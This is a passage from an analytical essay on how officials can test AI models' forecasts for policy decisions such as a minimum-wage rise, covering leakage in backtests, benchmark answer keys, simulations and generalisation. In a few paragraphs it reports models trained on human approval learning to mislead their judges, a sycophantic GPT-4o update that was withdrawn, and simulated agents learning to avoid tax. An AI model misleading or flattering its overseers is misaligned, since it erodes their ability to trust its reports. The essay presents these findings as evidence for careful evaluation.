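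1. Choose an earlier rise and fix a date shortly before the government announced it.
2. Give the model only what existed on that date: the proposal, the research then in print, and the wage and employment figures as first published. Statistical offices revise their figures for years, so today's number for a past year is often not the one that officials saw. Web search stays off.
3. Record the forecast of job losses, its interval and the recommendation before anyone looks up what happened.
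4. Compare the forecast with an answer key, which is usually the best later estimate of how many jobs the rise eliminated.

The official should grade the forecast, not the recommendation, which also depends on values. Choosing the past decisions by a rule, such as every national rise in a group of countries over ten years, also helps because people mostly remember triumphs and disasters, which are a poor sample of ordinary policy.

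A backtest can give a misleading result for two reasons. The model may already know the outcome, and the answer key may be wrong.

### Models that already know the outcome

Suppose the official picks Germany, which introduced its first national minimum wage in 2015. Beforehand, some economists predicted that it would eliminate several hundred thousand jobs. Later studies, including a 2022 paper by Christian Dustmann and colleagues, found that pay rose and employment did not fall. A current model's training data almost certainly include some of this research, and telling the model that the year is 2014 doesn't remove it. If the model forecasts few job losses, its forecast will look better than those economists' predictions, but it may only be repeating the result.

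Even a moderate amount of leakage, where the model remembers answers to the test, raises a score noticeably. A model that remembers 30% of the answers and gets 60% of the others right will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%.

A model's stated knowledge cutoff doesn't rule out leakage. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) built a backtest from 1,233 laws, regulations and other official policies on AI. They checked several models for leakage by asking about six outcomes from 2023 or later. A version of GPT-3.5 whose training data supposedly end in September 2021 got four right, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all six. A small Qwen model got only one, but it reproduced many events from after its cutoff when the researchers tested it another way. An official therefore can't conclude that a backtest is free of leakage just because the model fails to say what happened in Germany when asked.

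Evaluators can disguise a past case to test whether a model is remembering it. Le and colleagues' protocol calls for three versions of each proposal: the original, one without hints of the outcome, and one that replaces the names with a general description. If a model does much better on the original, it is probably relying on memory. But "a large European country adopting its first national minimum wage in the mid-2010s" is easy to recognise as Germany, and if the official changes enough details to hide that, Germany's results may no longer be a valid basis for judging the advice.

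Another check is to change the facts so that the remembered answer should be wrong. In an earlier version of their system, Le and colleagues took five real proposals and reversed the main political incentive in each. One was a vetoed bill to license the most advanced AI models. When the researchers set it a week after a catastrophic AI attack, the model gave it an 82% chance of adoption. All five predictions flipped as expected, so the model wasn't just repeating remembered outcomes. But nobody knows what would have happened to the altered proposals, so researchers can't check whether the new predictions were accurate.

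As with trials, the most reliable protection is to use only decisions made after the model's training ended. But good estimates of job losses from a minimum wage take years to appear, and by then developers will have released newer models, trained on data that may include the estimates. An evaluator can keep an old model for the test, but the results will be for a model that nobody uses any more.

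### An answer key that is itself an estimate

To grade forecasts of a policy's effect, researchers need Y(0), the outcome without the policy. They have to estimate it with a synthetic control or some other comparison, and their estimate can easily be less accurate than the forecasts.

Suppose one model forecast that a past rise would cost 10,000 jobs and another forecast 30,000. The best later study puts the loss at 22,000, with a standard error of 15,000. The second forecast is closer to that estimate, but the first was more accurate if the real loss was under 20,000. Going by the study alone, there is about a 45% chance of that, so this backtest is barely better than chance at picking the better forecaster. Such errors would tend to cancel over many past decisions, unless the studies were all wrong in the same direction.

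The standard error leaves out researchers' choices about how to analyse the data, and those choices can affect the results more than chance does. For a 2022 paper, Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke, Alexander Wuttke and colleagues measured this by giving 73 teams of social scientists the same international survey data and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The teams worked independently and submitted 1,253 statistical models in total.

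About 58% of the models showed no statistically clear effect, 25% showed that immigration reduced support, and 17% showed that it increased support. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of their 89 written conclusions (some teams reached more than one), supported it in 23, and judged that the data couldn't test it in 12. Breznau and colleagues then recorded every identifiable choice the teams had made, such as which countries and control variables to include. These choices, together with the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs, explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results. In a later analysis of the same experiment, the economist George Borjas and Breznau found that teams in favour of immigration tended to report more positive effects on support than teams opposed to it.

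An evaluator who used one team's result as the answer key could have passed or failed the same model depending on the team chosen. The question was hard because the data compared whole countries, with nothing like random assignment. Teams would probably agree more about a clean natural experiment, though two pairs of economists reached opposite results on New Jersey's minimum wage.

The official can still use an imprecise answer key when the decision needs only a rough estimate. In the minimum-wage example, the advice changes only if more than 7.4% of the affected workers lose their jobs. Suppose five studies of a past rise produce estimates from a 1% gain in jobs to a 2% loss. They can't establish whether a forecast of a 1% loss was better than a forecast of no loss, but all five imply that a forecast of a 10% loss was badly wrong. A backtest can therefore catch a model that makes errors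 of that size on past rises, which would be dangerous to rely on here.

Official inquiries might also provide answers to check a model's against. Le and colleagues gave a model the neutral facts of 11 governance failures, including the Fukushima nuclear accident and the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, and asked which safeguard had failed. Its answer matched the inquiry's finding in eight cases. These inquiries are famous, so there is a serious risk that the model had seen their findings in training. Inquiries also tend to judge a decision by its outcome.

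### Which bills pass, and whom they help

Evaluators can check whether a bill became law without estimating what would have happened under a different decision. GPS-Bench includes this question, and its tests use policies from 2024 onwards.

Ordinary accuracy would be a poor measure here. Of 558 AI-related bills introduced in the US Congress since 2015, 14 became law, so a forecaster who always predicts failure is right more than 97% of the time. Le and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of a forecaster's accuracy on adopted measures and on failed ones, under which always predicting failure scores 0.50.

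| What the forecaster had to go on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the jurisdiction | 0.86 |
| The bill | 0.80 |
| The bill and the events leading up to it | 0.89 |

A simple rule that used only a measure's jurisdiction predicted whether it would pass better than a model given the bill. The collection mixes jurisdictions where most recorded measures passed with others, such as the US Congress, where most fail, so jurisdiction alone is a strong predictor. When the model was also given earlier events, it did slightly better than the rule. Without the rule's score in the first row for comparison, a score of 0.80 or 0.89 would seem impressive.

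Leakage may have inflated the model's scores too. The forecaster saw a summary of each bill. The researchers removed obvious clues such as "signed into law", but they acknowledge elsewhere that the summaries reveal the outcome for most US bills. When models saw only the titles of 329 US bills, they scored between 0.51 and 0.55, hardly better than guessing. But a title also contains much less legitimate information than a summary, so nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to leakage.

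A clean test would use bills decided after the model's training cutoff, but recent failed bills are scarce. A bill can become law on any day but usually counts as failed only when the legislature's term ends, up to two years later. Le and colleagues found only three usable recent failures: a state bill that a governor vetoed and two international measures that their sponsors withdrew. Half of the balanced accuracy score would have depended on these three, and one wrong answer among them would have lowered the score by 17 points out of 100.

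They left that test out of their main results and instead filed 68 dated predictions about pending bills, which they will score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. No model can have had access to those outcomes. But if the bills pass at the usual rate for AI bills in Congress, only one or two of the 68 will become law, so nearly all the test cases will be bills that failed.

The second part of GPS-Bench tests something closer to what an adviser does. The model is given a policy and the groups it affects, and predicts whether the policy helps or harms each group. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give the two answers equal weight. Always choosing the more common answer scores 0.39. GPT-3.5 scored 0.77 when it judged all the groups together. The score fell to 0.65 when separate GPT-3.5 agents each played one group and judged that group's interests. Letting the agents exchange messages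 for three rounds raised it only to 0.70.

Le and colleagues attribute the gap to what each agent can see. A rule that restricts online platforms may help consumers and rival firms, and a model can work this out more easily if it considers all the groups at once. Newer models from DeepSeek and Alibaba showed the same pattern, with 0.71 for joint answers and 0.60 to 0.64 for separate agents. Using a separate agent for every interest group was less accurate here, though a supplier might describe it as the more sophisticated product.

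People made the answer key for this part by reading public records and coding each group as helped or harmed, which takes judgement. In the record for the American CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, Intel is coded as harmed because the government turned its grants into a stake of about 10% in the company. Someone else could reasonably code Intel as helped because it received billions of dollars. The key also records only the direction of an effect. For the minimum wage, a model could get full marks by predicting that low-paid workers gain and employers lose, which the official already knew.

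### Five rule changes on Weibo

A Chinese study came closer to the official's question by testing predictions of what would happen after a rule changed. Weibo, a Chinese social network, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers five changes to this scheme between November 2023 and October 2025. One opened it to more users, and another introduced payments of 5 to 50 yuan for each approved correction. For each change, forecasters predicted whether each of four measures of activity, such as the number of corrections submitted, would rise, fall or stay about the same over the first two weeks and over days 29 to 90, making 40 questions in all.

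Fan and colleagues built the answer key by fitting a statistical model to activity before each change and projecting it forward to estimate what would have happened without the change. The answer was "increase" if actual activity was more than 20% above the projection and "decrease" if it was more than 20% below. The forecasters, four language models and 12 people who knew the scheme well, saw the text of the new rule and up to 90 days of earlier data.

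| Forecaster | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52% |
| The 12 people, on average | 50% |
| "Increase" every time | 40% |
| Qwen3.6 | 39% |

Astra got about seven more of the 40 questions right than the average person. That is encouraging, but the questions cover only five rule changes, and most of the increases in the answer key followed two of them, the wider access and the payments. Someone who answered "increase" to every question about those two and "no change" to the rest would have scored 60%. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the key, but this one requires little more than expecting people to do more of what they are paid for or newly allowed to do. The human figure is also an average of individual scores, and the group's majority answers might have scored higher.

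The third change shows a weakness in the key. Weibo updated its published description of how corrections work, but Fan and colleagues could not confirm when the rules took effect. The key records activity falling on five of the eight questions and rising on none. A revised help page probably didn't drive contributors away. More likely, interest was fading for some other reason that the projection missed. If so, a forecaster who correctly expected no effect lost marks for it. Fan and colleagues do not claim that the rules caused the changes in activity.

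They report no check for leakage either, although all five changes came before Astra's stated cutoff of April 2026. The daily counts are obscure, but Chinese websites may well have discussed whether the payments attracted more contributors.

Fan and colleagues also tried to forecast daily activity with a simulation of Weibo's contributors. The language models helped choose the simulation's settings. The simulated ups and downs hardly matched the real ones. The average correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.16 across the models and the four measures, even though the simulation had used data from the first 10 to 30 days after each change to adjust its settings.

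### Invented worlds with known causes

An invented society avoids both weaknesses of a backtest. The AI's training data cannot contain the outcome, and the examiner can run the society with and without a policy, as Lee and colleagues did by copying saved games of Freeciv.

In 2017 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set out to test social science using simulated societies. Its Ground Truth programme built causal rules into these societies so that examiners could see how well researchers identified those rules (DARPA, 2017). Naugle (2020) explains in *DARPA Ground Truth Program Overview* that one reason for this approach is that nobody can check whether a method is valid without knowing the true causes.

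Four teams each built a simulated world, and research teams had to study it without knowing its rules. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes one research team's experience. In one world, the inhabitants of a city worked, made friends and caught diseases. Others featured elections between rival groups, a hurricane, and a state in civil conflict. Over 30 months, the teams went through three rounds of three tasks, and the worlds became more complicated each round.

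The first task was to explain the world by drawing a diagram of what caused what. The second was to predict what would happen next, sometimes after a hypothetical change. The third was to prescribe policies to reach a goal, such as fewer deaths, and the builders then ran the simulation with those policies. During the first two rounds, the teams had to request data as they would in real life, for example by ordering a survey. In the last round they received all the data, hundreds of gigabytes.

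The two main research teams did poorly at finding causes. Most of the variables in their diagrams existed, but the teams found only 6% to 62% of each world's variables, depending on the world and the round. They did worse on causal links, where at most 43% of the links in a diagram were real and no diagram contained more than 27% of the links in its world. The share of acceptable answers ranged from 4% to 75% for predictions and from 25% to 100% for prescriptions. These shares can't be compared between worlds because each world had its own questions.

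Teams that understood more of the causes didn't clearly predict better, and collecting more data showed no clear benefit. With so few teams and worlds, real benefits could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the results are a reason not to judge an adviser's explanation by whether its recommendation works. A team could prescribe a policy that worked while missing nearly three-quarters of the causal links, perhaps because one strong cause was enough to reach the goal.

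Graziul and colleagues attribute some of their mistakes to the everyday labels in their data. They assumed that the things labelled worked as they do in reality, which was often false. They expected some features to exist because human behaviour seemed impossible without them, and ignored others, such as hunger, because they seemed too basic to matter. They also found that methods used alone solved few of the problems, and that the team did better when separate groups tried competing approaches.

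Language models are probably at least as prone to this mistake, since they learned words like "wage" and "unemployment" from text about real economies. An examiner can test for it by running a model on the same invented economy twice, once with the usual labels and once with neutral ones such as "variable A". If the model does worse with the familiar labels, it is applying what it has read instead of analysing the data. What it has read is useful for advising on a real minimum wage, though, so a model that fails with neutral labels isn't necessarily a bad adviser.

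### Simulations that design policy

The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce presented in 2020, used an invented economy for a different purpose, to design income taxes. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income, and more skilled workers earned more from each house. Over a huge number of runs, the workers learned by trial and error to increase their own well-being, while a simulated government learned in the same way to set tax rates that increased a combined measure of equality and productivity.

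The resulting taxes scored 16% higher on that measure than taxes set by a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. The workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes, which nobody had programmed them to do. A treasury could use such a simulation to look for loopholes before a law takes effect.

Ground Truth tested whether people could discover how a society works. The AI Economist did not face that problem, because its government could rerun the same economy as often as it needed, which real governments can't do. When Zheng and colleagues had people recruited online play a simplified version, the AI's taxes did about as well as Saez's formula on equality and productivity, so the 16% lead did not carry over to human players. The AI's taxes did beat the formula on another measure, which gives more weight to people with low incomes.

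Researchers now also build societies of language-model agents that talk, bargain and form alliances in ordinary English. The simulated stakeholders who criticised RAND's crime strategy were a small example. Le and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg of 35 studies of such simulations. In 15 of those studies, the researchers judged the agents' behaviour only by whether it seemed plausible and did not compare it with what real people or institutions did.

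Plausibility is weak evidence because language models are very good at producing it. In one of Le and colleagues' simulations, 13 agents played governments and companies affected by the 2022 American controls on exporting advanced chips to China. The agents formed 77 alliances, none of which included both an American and a Chinese party. When the researchers instructed each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 alliances included both, and the agents produced detailed and equally believable compromises. Le and colleagues accept that the instruction caused the difference. An analyst who saw only the first result might have concluded that no compromise was possible.

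A simulation can match what happened and still be wrong about how it came about. In another run, agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed that the two firms jointly supply computing power to an American research programme. Both firms did contribute, Nvidia $30 million and Microsoft $20 million. But they had no deal with each other, and were two of six firms that made separate commitments to a programme the government had organised.

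Using more language models as judges doesn't help much. An earlier version of Le and colleagues' system chose among three measures in each of 15 policy problems, and in 14 it picked the one that a panel of five simulated experts favoured most. The researchers point out that the system and the panel were both language models, and that they have not compared the choices with those of human experts.

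### What success in a simulation permits

Two equally sensible simulations can support opposite advice on the minimum wage. Suppose it rises from £10 to £11 an hour in two simulated towns. In the first, one large employer has 100 workers at £10, and each brings in £14 an hour. The employer could attract ten more by offering £11, but would have to pay everyone £11, and hourly profit would fall from £400 to £330. Once the law requires £11 anyway, hiring the extra ten increases profit from £300 to £330, so employment rises by ten. In the second town, many employers compete for 100 workers, four of whom bring in less than £11 an hour and lose their jobs after the rise.

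Economists take both kinds of labour market seriously. They call the first monopsony, where an employer has enough power to hold wages down. The builder decides which kind the simulation contains, so the official can't use the simulated gain of ten jobs or loss of four to work out which town the country resembles. That requires evidence from real employers.

The official can conclude only that the rise will have roughly this effect if employers behave as the simulation assumes. If the recommendation is the same in both towns, the official can worry less about how much power employers have. If it reverses, the decision depends on that power, and the ministry can collect data on it. Officials can also use a simulation to spot a bad adviser, because a model that can't work out the effect of a wage rise in a town with ten simple rules, even with all the data, hardly deserves trust on a national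 economy.

A claim about the real number of jobs needs to be checked against real results. Luke Hewitt, who worked on the simulated survey experiments with GPT-4, said in *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) that users need to ask whether their case is close enough to those on which the model has been validated. He didn't yet have that confidence in most instances. For a simulated labour market, the closest cases are earlier minimum-wage rises. The supplier should fit the simulation to some of these rises and then use it to predict the job losses from others. A simulation that matches the level of employment may still get the effect of a rise wrong, just as realistic survey answers did not guarantee accurate effects. The official should also compare the simulation with several independent studies of those rises, not only the one the supplier prefers.

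## Whether skill on testable questions carries over to untestable ones

By this point the official may know how well a model forecasts unemployment, how closely it predicts the results of trials and how it did on earlier wage rises. To rely on its advice about next year's minimum wage, the official has to assume that a model with a good record on questions with known answers will do about as well on a question whose answer will never be known.

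Nobody can directly test whether skill on testable questions carries over to untestable ones, because scoring the untestable ones would require knowing their answers. Researchers can only test nearby versions of this assumption, for example by training a model on one kind of question and scoring it on another. Other evidence, most of it older than today's models, concerns a limit on every forecaster, human or machine: how well results from one place predict results in another.

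### What developers can reward

After a model's initial training, developers improve it by giving it tasks and rewarding good answers. In mathematics, a program can compare each answer with the correct one, and in programming it can run the code. The model can practise on huge numbers of such tasks, and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. No program can grade "raise the minimum wage by 10%" this way, because the effects take years to appear and the grader would also need Y(0), the outcome without the increase. A sceptic can therefore accept all the reported progress in mathematics and still doubt that the new model gives better policy advice than the old one.

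When no program can check a model's answers, developers often train it by rewarding the answers people prefer. This favours advice that pleases or persuades. In a 2024 paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers about long texts and programming problems. Training on human approval did not make the answers correct more often, but after it people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. An official who reads a memo on the minimum wage between meetings has similarly little time to judge it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and partly blamed a new reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

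Some developers now have a second model grade each answer against a list of criteria, a method that Anisha Gunjal and colleagues described in *Rubrics as Rewards* in 2025. This method rewards flattery less. But a rubric for policy advice can only reward what experts think good advice contains, and a convincing memo can meet every criterion and still recommend a bad policy.

Forecasting offers a better signal, because events eventually settle the question. In the 2025 paper *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Nikhil Chandak and colleagues used software to write questions from news articles and trained small models to answer them. On later events, a model with 8 billion parameters matched much larger commercial ones. Its calibration also improved on standard tests unrelated to forecasting, which is some of the best evidence that calibration learned on one kind of question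 can carry over to others.

For policy, though, rewarding accurate forecasts about adopted policies can train a model to give the wrong estimate. In the boom-and-slump example, it will train the model to forecast 5.0% unemployment with the rise, because that forecast scored better than the 5.8% the official needed. Developers could reward the right quantity by using results from randomised trials, but these are scarce. Vivalt ended up with only 36 usable papers.

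### How far training has carried over

In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most that did well in mathematics had gained little in other fields. They then trained the model Qwen3-14B on mathematics in two ways. Rewarding it for correct answers also improved its results in other fields, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made those results worse. So whether a skill carries over depends partly on how the model acquired it, which an official usually can't find out.

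Researchers who study the oversight of AI have faced a similar problem, which is how people can train a system on questions they can't answer themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model about as capable as GPT-2 as a stand-in for the people. It labelled the training questions, with many mistakes, and the researchers trained the far more capable GPT-4 on those labels. Because they had the correct answers, they could measure how far the student surpassed its teacher:

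share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct answers − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, a student trained on the teacher's answers 75%, and a student trained on correct answers 90%, the first student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the second student, or 50% of the gap. GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training encouraged it to keep its own confident answers. But when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, it recovered only about 10% with ordinary training. Judging policy advice is probably closer to that task than to the others.

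OpenAI disbanded the team behind this work in May 2024, but others continued it. Peter Hase and colleagues found that year that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on the hard ones. These results are encouraging, but people already knew the answers to the hard questions, and the models' earlier training had probably covered much of the relevant material. Training on the easy questions may therefore only have brought out knowledge the models already had, and that knowledge could not include the effect of a reform that nobody has tried.

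### How poorly one trial predicts the next

Governments often treat an evaluation of a programme in one place as a forecast for the next. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2019) tested this on 635 evaluations of 20 types of development programme, such as deworming, microfinance and school meals. For the median combination of programme and outcome, other studies correctly predicted the sign of a similar study's effect 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 67% figure comes from conference slides, and *Generalisability* gives 61% for the published version (Vivalt, 2020).

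Predictions of effect size were worse. The typical error was 2.15 times the average effect, so if a programme raises school attendance by 2 percentage points on average, a forecast for another site would typically be off by 4.3 points. Sampling error explained only 9% of the variation between studies, so larger trials would have helped little.

Exceptions included bed nets, which reduced malaria, and cash payments tied to schooling, which raised enrolment, both consistently enough to predict the sign of the effect at least 90% of the time. For microfinance and financial education, most predictions were hardly better than chance. Crime programmes have also had inconsistent results. City Journal counted 22 kinds of programme that American researchers had tested more than once. The only kind that worked every time was making owners clean up neglected properties, which they had tested twice.

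Deaton and Cartwright (2018) explain why the result of a sound trial may not predict the result of the next one. A cause usually needs other conditions, which they call support factors, to have an effect. A television left on can burn a house down, but only if the wiring is faulty or there is something nearby to catch fire. Cash payments for school attendance work where parents want the money and don't much mind their children going to school, and where there are schools close enough to attend. The programme has succeeded in many countries because these conditions hold there. A forecaster who doesn't know the conditions is like Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects the farmer to feed it every morning because he always has, until he kills it on Christmas Day.

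Studies may disagree partly because researchers ran them differently. *Sign Congruence, External Validity, and Replication* argues that two studies need essentially the same design before comparing them can show anything about how places differ. Vivalt's figures may therefore overstate how much the effects themselves vary. Choosing studies from the right country isn't a simple fix. A commenter on *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, apparently Vivalt, wrote that a result from Kenya doesn't predict other results in Kenya very well.

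A forecaster can do better by using details such as who runs the programme. Vivalt found that such characteristics appreciably reduced the unexplained variation. This favours language models, which can read the whole plan of a trial, and may partly explain why Astra predicted the results of recent trials with smaller errors than averages of earlier studies did. But of the 39 papers from which Vivalt drew questions, 37 used random assignment. The other two, about banning phones in schools and stopping people from buying sugary drinks with food benefits, are too few to establish how well models predict the effects of rules that governments impose.

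### When a policy changes prices and behaviour

Even when a trial correctly measures a change's effect on its participants, the effect can be different when the whole country adopts the change. Deaton and Cartwright imagine a new way of using fertiliser that raises cocoa yields. If it raises them by 20%, farmers who use it in a trial sell 20% more cocoa at the usual price and earn 20% more. If every cocoa farmer uses it, the supply of cocoa rises and the price falls. If the price falls by 30%, farmers earn 16% less than before (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84).

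Scale can also have the opposite effect. The trial in 100 towns, for example, could overstate the job losses from a national wage rise, so an official can't just shrink every effect by a standard percentage.

The Lucas critique of economic forecasting models is especially serious when people act on what they expect future policy to be. Suppose a café could buy a machine that, at current wages, would cost £900 more over ten years than the work it replaces. A minimum wage rise adds £200 a year to the cost of that work. If inflation erodes the rise over four years, the machine saves an extra 200 + 150 + 100 + 50 = £500, and the café keeps its staff. If the government promises to maintain the rise in real terms, the machine saves an extra £2,000 and the café buys it. The two rises look identical in the first year. A model fitted to rises of the first kind could predict the effects of every one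 accurately and still underestimate the job losses from the second.

Temporary trials can mislead in the other direction. The American income-tax experiments of the 1960s and 1970s lasted only a few years. Deaton and Cartwright compare them to a fire sale on leisure, because a person facing a high tax rate for a short time can take a holiday and earn the money later, which isn't possible when the tax is permanent.

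Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues point out in *Bridging the gap* that a government's fraud-detection software needs constant updating because people who want to evade it adapt to it. They write about systems that decide individual cases, but an employer who relabels staff as self-employed to avoid a minimum wage is adapting to a policy in much the same way.

Measured effects tend to shrink when governments take over programmes. In Vivalt's slides, programmes run by governments had effects about 0.05 to 0.06 SD smaller than those run by academics or charities. That is about the size of Astra's median error, so a forecaster who ignores who will run a programme could double a typical error. In a 2022 paper, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges, small changes such as a reworded letter, in academic journals and in two units that ran them for American governments. The average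 nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 in the units. They attributed most of the gap to journals favouring striking results, so scale itself explains less of it than it seems to. The same bias may affect the language models, whose training data includes those journals.

A good record is also weak evidence about the risk of disaster. If none of 60 comparable wage rises caused a collapse in employment, the chance of one next time could still be almost 5%, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%, the official would need about 300 such rises without a collapse, all under similar conditions, and few policies have a history that long.

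### Reasons to extend some trust

Large decisions depend partly on smaller causal questions, many of which researchers have answered. Suppose a million workers get a 10% raise, and their wages make up 30% of their employers' costs. Those costs then rise by 3%. If employers pass two-thirds of the increase on to customers, prices rise by 2%. If each 1% increase in prices reduces sales by 0.5%, sales fall by 1%. If employers then cut staff in proportion, 10,000 of the workers lose their jobs.

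The official can look up the share of costs and check the other figures against earlier research. The difference between a town and a country affects an identifiable figure in the calculation, the drop in sales when prices rise. If only one town raised its wage, customers could shop in a neighboring town, so each 1% rise in prices might reduce sales by 1.5%, and the same calculation would give a 3% job loss.

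Deaton and Cartwright, despite their doubts, describe a success of this kind. Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid parents whose children attended school. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin treated the payment as a cut in what a child could earn by working and a rise in the parents' income. They tried to predict the trial's results from what was already known about those two changes, with few extra assumptions, and partly succeeded.

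The weakness of this method is that the list of steps may be incomplete. The wage calculation leaves out machines, lower staff turnover and employers' power over wages. Any of these could change the answer, and the last could turn the loss into a gain. A model may estimate every listed step well and still omit the most important one. Splitting a decision into steps therefore reduces the part that nobody can test, but it doesn't settle whether the list is complete.

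Defenders of AI advice also point out that a finance ministry asks its economists about untried reforms because they have been right about smaller matters. They argue that it would be inconsistent not to treat a model the same way. But the ministry could also be consistent by trusting its economists less. In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that expert intuition is reliable only in a fairly regular environment where the expert has had long practice with feedback. National reforms offer little regularity or practice with feedback, and Tetlock's experts forecast about as badly as this would suggest.

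There is some evidence that more capable models also predict effects better. Vivalt compared models' errors with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the more capable models tended to make smaller errors. But the comparison included only six models, and the biggest difference was between GPT-5.1 and all the others. The trend may not extend far, since the more capable models did worse at long range in the measles forecasts.

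A model could reduce the problem by giving a wide interval on questions where its record isn't relevant. Most models' intervals were well calibrated in recent trials, but it is less clear whether they would be on a new kind of question. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to estimate whether they could answer a question correctly. The estimates remained useful on new kinds of tasks but were less well calibrated. An official can treat a wide interval as a warning, but a narrow one on an unfamiliar question is weak evidence that the forecast is reliable.

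### Widening the interval for the minimum wage

The official can use the model's error on tested cases as a starting estimate and raise it for each way the decision differs from those cases. Neither side of this argument justifies trusting the forecast completely or ignoring it.

1. Choose the tested cases that most resemble the decision, and find the model's typical error on them.
2. List the differences in scale, novelty, delay, adversaries and irreversibility.
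3. Estimate how much extra error each difference could cause, and write down the reason. If the direction is known, move the forecast as well.
4. Combine the errors and compare the new interval with the break-even.

Astra's record on trials corresponded to a typical error of 36,000 jobs. The extra errors below are invented, but an official would have to choose similar numbers.

| Difference | Recent trials | The 10% rise | Extra typical error (jobs) |
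|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Mostly limited groups of people | Every employer at once, so prices adjust | 30,000 |
| Novelty | None about a minimum wage | Similar to past rises | 10,000 |
| Delay | Often a short follow-up | Firms may replace staff with machines over many years | 25,000 |
| Adversaries | Usually little reason to evade | Employers can relabel staff as self-employed | 15,000 |
| Irreversibility | The trial ends | Cutting the wage later is politically hard | None |

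If these errors are independent, the official squares them, adds them and takes the square root. In thousands of jobs, that gives

√(36² + 30² + 10² + 25² + 15²) ≈ 56.

On a bell curve, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the forecast. The interval around the forecast of 10,000 lost jobs therefore runs from a gain of 62,000 jobs to a loss of 82,000, and the chance of losing more than the break-even of 74,000 jobs rises from about 4% to 13%. If all the errors tended to run in the same direction, their standard deviations would add up to 116,000 jobs and the chance would be about 29%.

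The official can compare this widening, a factor of about 1.6, with how well earlier results predict new ones. Schorfheide and You (2025), in *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, grouped studies of similar effects and randomly held back one from each group. They used the others to build an interval that should have contained the held-back result 80% of the time if every study in the group measured the same effect. The intervals contained 73% of the held-back results for microcredit, although there were only 15 groups, and 64–71% for psychology experiments repeated at 36 sites. They contained only 38–42% for nudges run by American government units.

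If results follow a bell curve, an interval meant to contain 80% of them but containing only 71% needs to be about 1.2 times as wide, and one containing only 40% needs to be about 2.4 times as wide. The nudge figure may be too pessimistic for a close comparison, because some groups combined trials with different aims. Schorfheide and You recommend multiplying standard errors by a "factor of safety" but don't specify its size. With a factor of 2.4, the chance that the wage rise passes the break-even point would be about 23%.

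Widening the interval equally on both sides leaves the average net gain in this example at £1,038 million a year, because each lost job costs the same £16,200. A wider interval matters more if the harm grows faster than the number of jobs lost, as it might if whole towns lost their main employers. Irreversibility means the country would have to live with a mistake for longer, but it doesn't add to the uncertainty about jobs.

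Evidence from more similar cases can narrow the interval again. In 2019 Doruk Cengiz and colleagues studied 138 minimum wage rises in American states, which averaged about 10%. Over the following five years, employment among affected workers rose by 2.8%. The standard error was 2.9 percentage points, or 29,000 jobs per million workers. These were real laws that applied to whole states, so the official can drop most of the allowance for scale, novelty and evasion. Suppose the official still allows 20,000 jobs for differences between American states and this country, and 15,000 for effects after the fifth year. The typical error is then √(29² + 20² + 15²), or about 38,000. Even if the official keeps the forecast of 10,000 lost jobs because other economists find losses, the chance that job losses pass the break-even point falls to about 5%.

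A decision such as joining a currency union has far fewer close cases. Suppose the same list produces an extra error of 200,000 jobs, which combined with the model's 36,000 gives a total of about 203,000. A new model with half the error on trials would reduce that total only to about 201,000, so its better score would give the government almost no reason to trust its advice on the union more than the old model's.

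## Checking advice when no outcome will be known

A model's record on trials is almost no help with a decision like joining a currency union, but the official can still test the advice itself without knowing the right answer. The official can check in minutes whether two of the model's answers contradict each other, in which case at least one is wrong. The official can also reword the question, ask several models, or have one model critique another's answer. These tests take anywhere from a few extra prompts to hours of reading, so it makes sense to start with the quickest.

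### Answers that can't all be true

Suppose the official asks four questions, each in a new conversation so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. The model gives a 40% chance that the government will raise the minimum wage, a 30% chance of unemployment above 6% if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Together these imply that the overall chance of unemployment above 6% is

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 20% = 24%.

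When the official asks for that chance directly, the model answers 35%.

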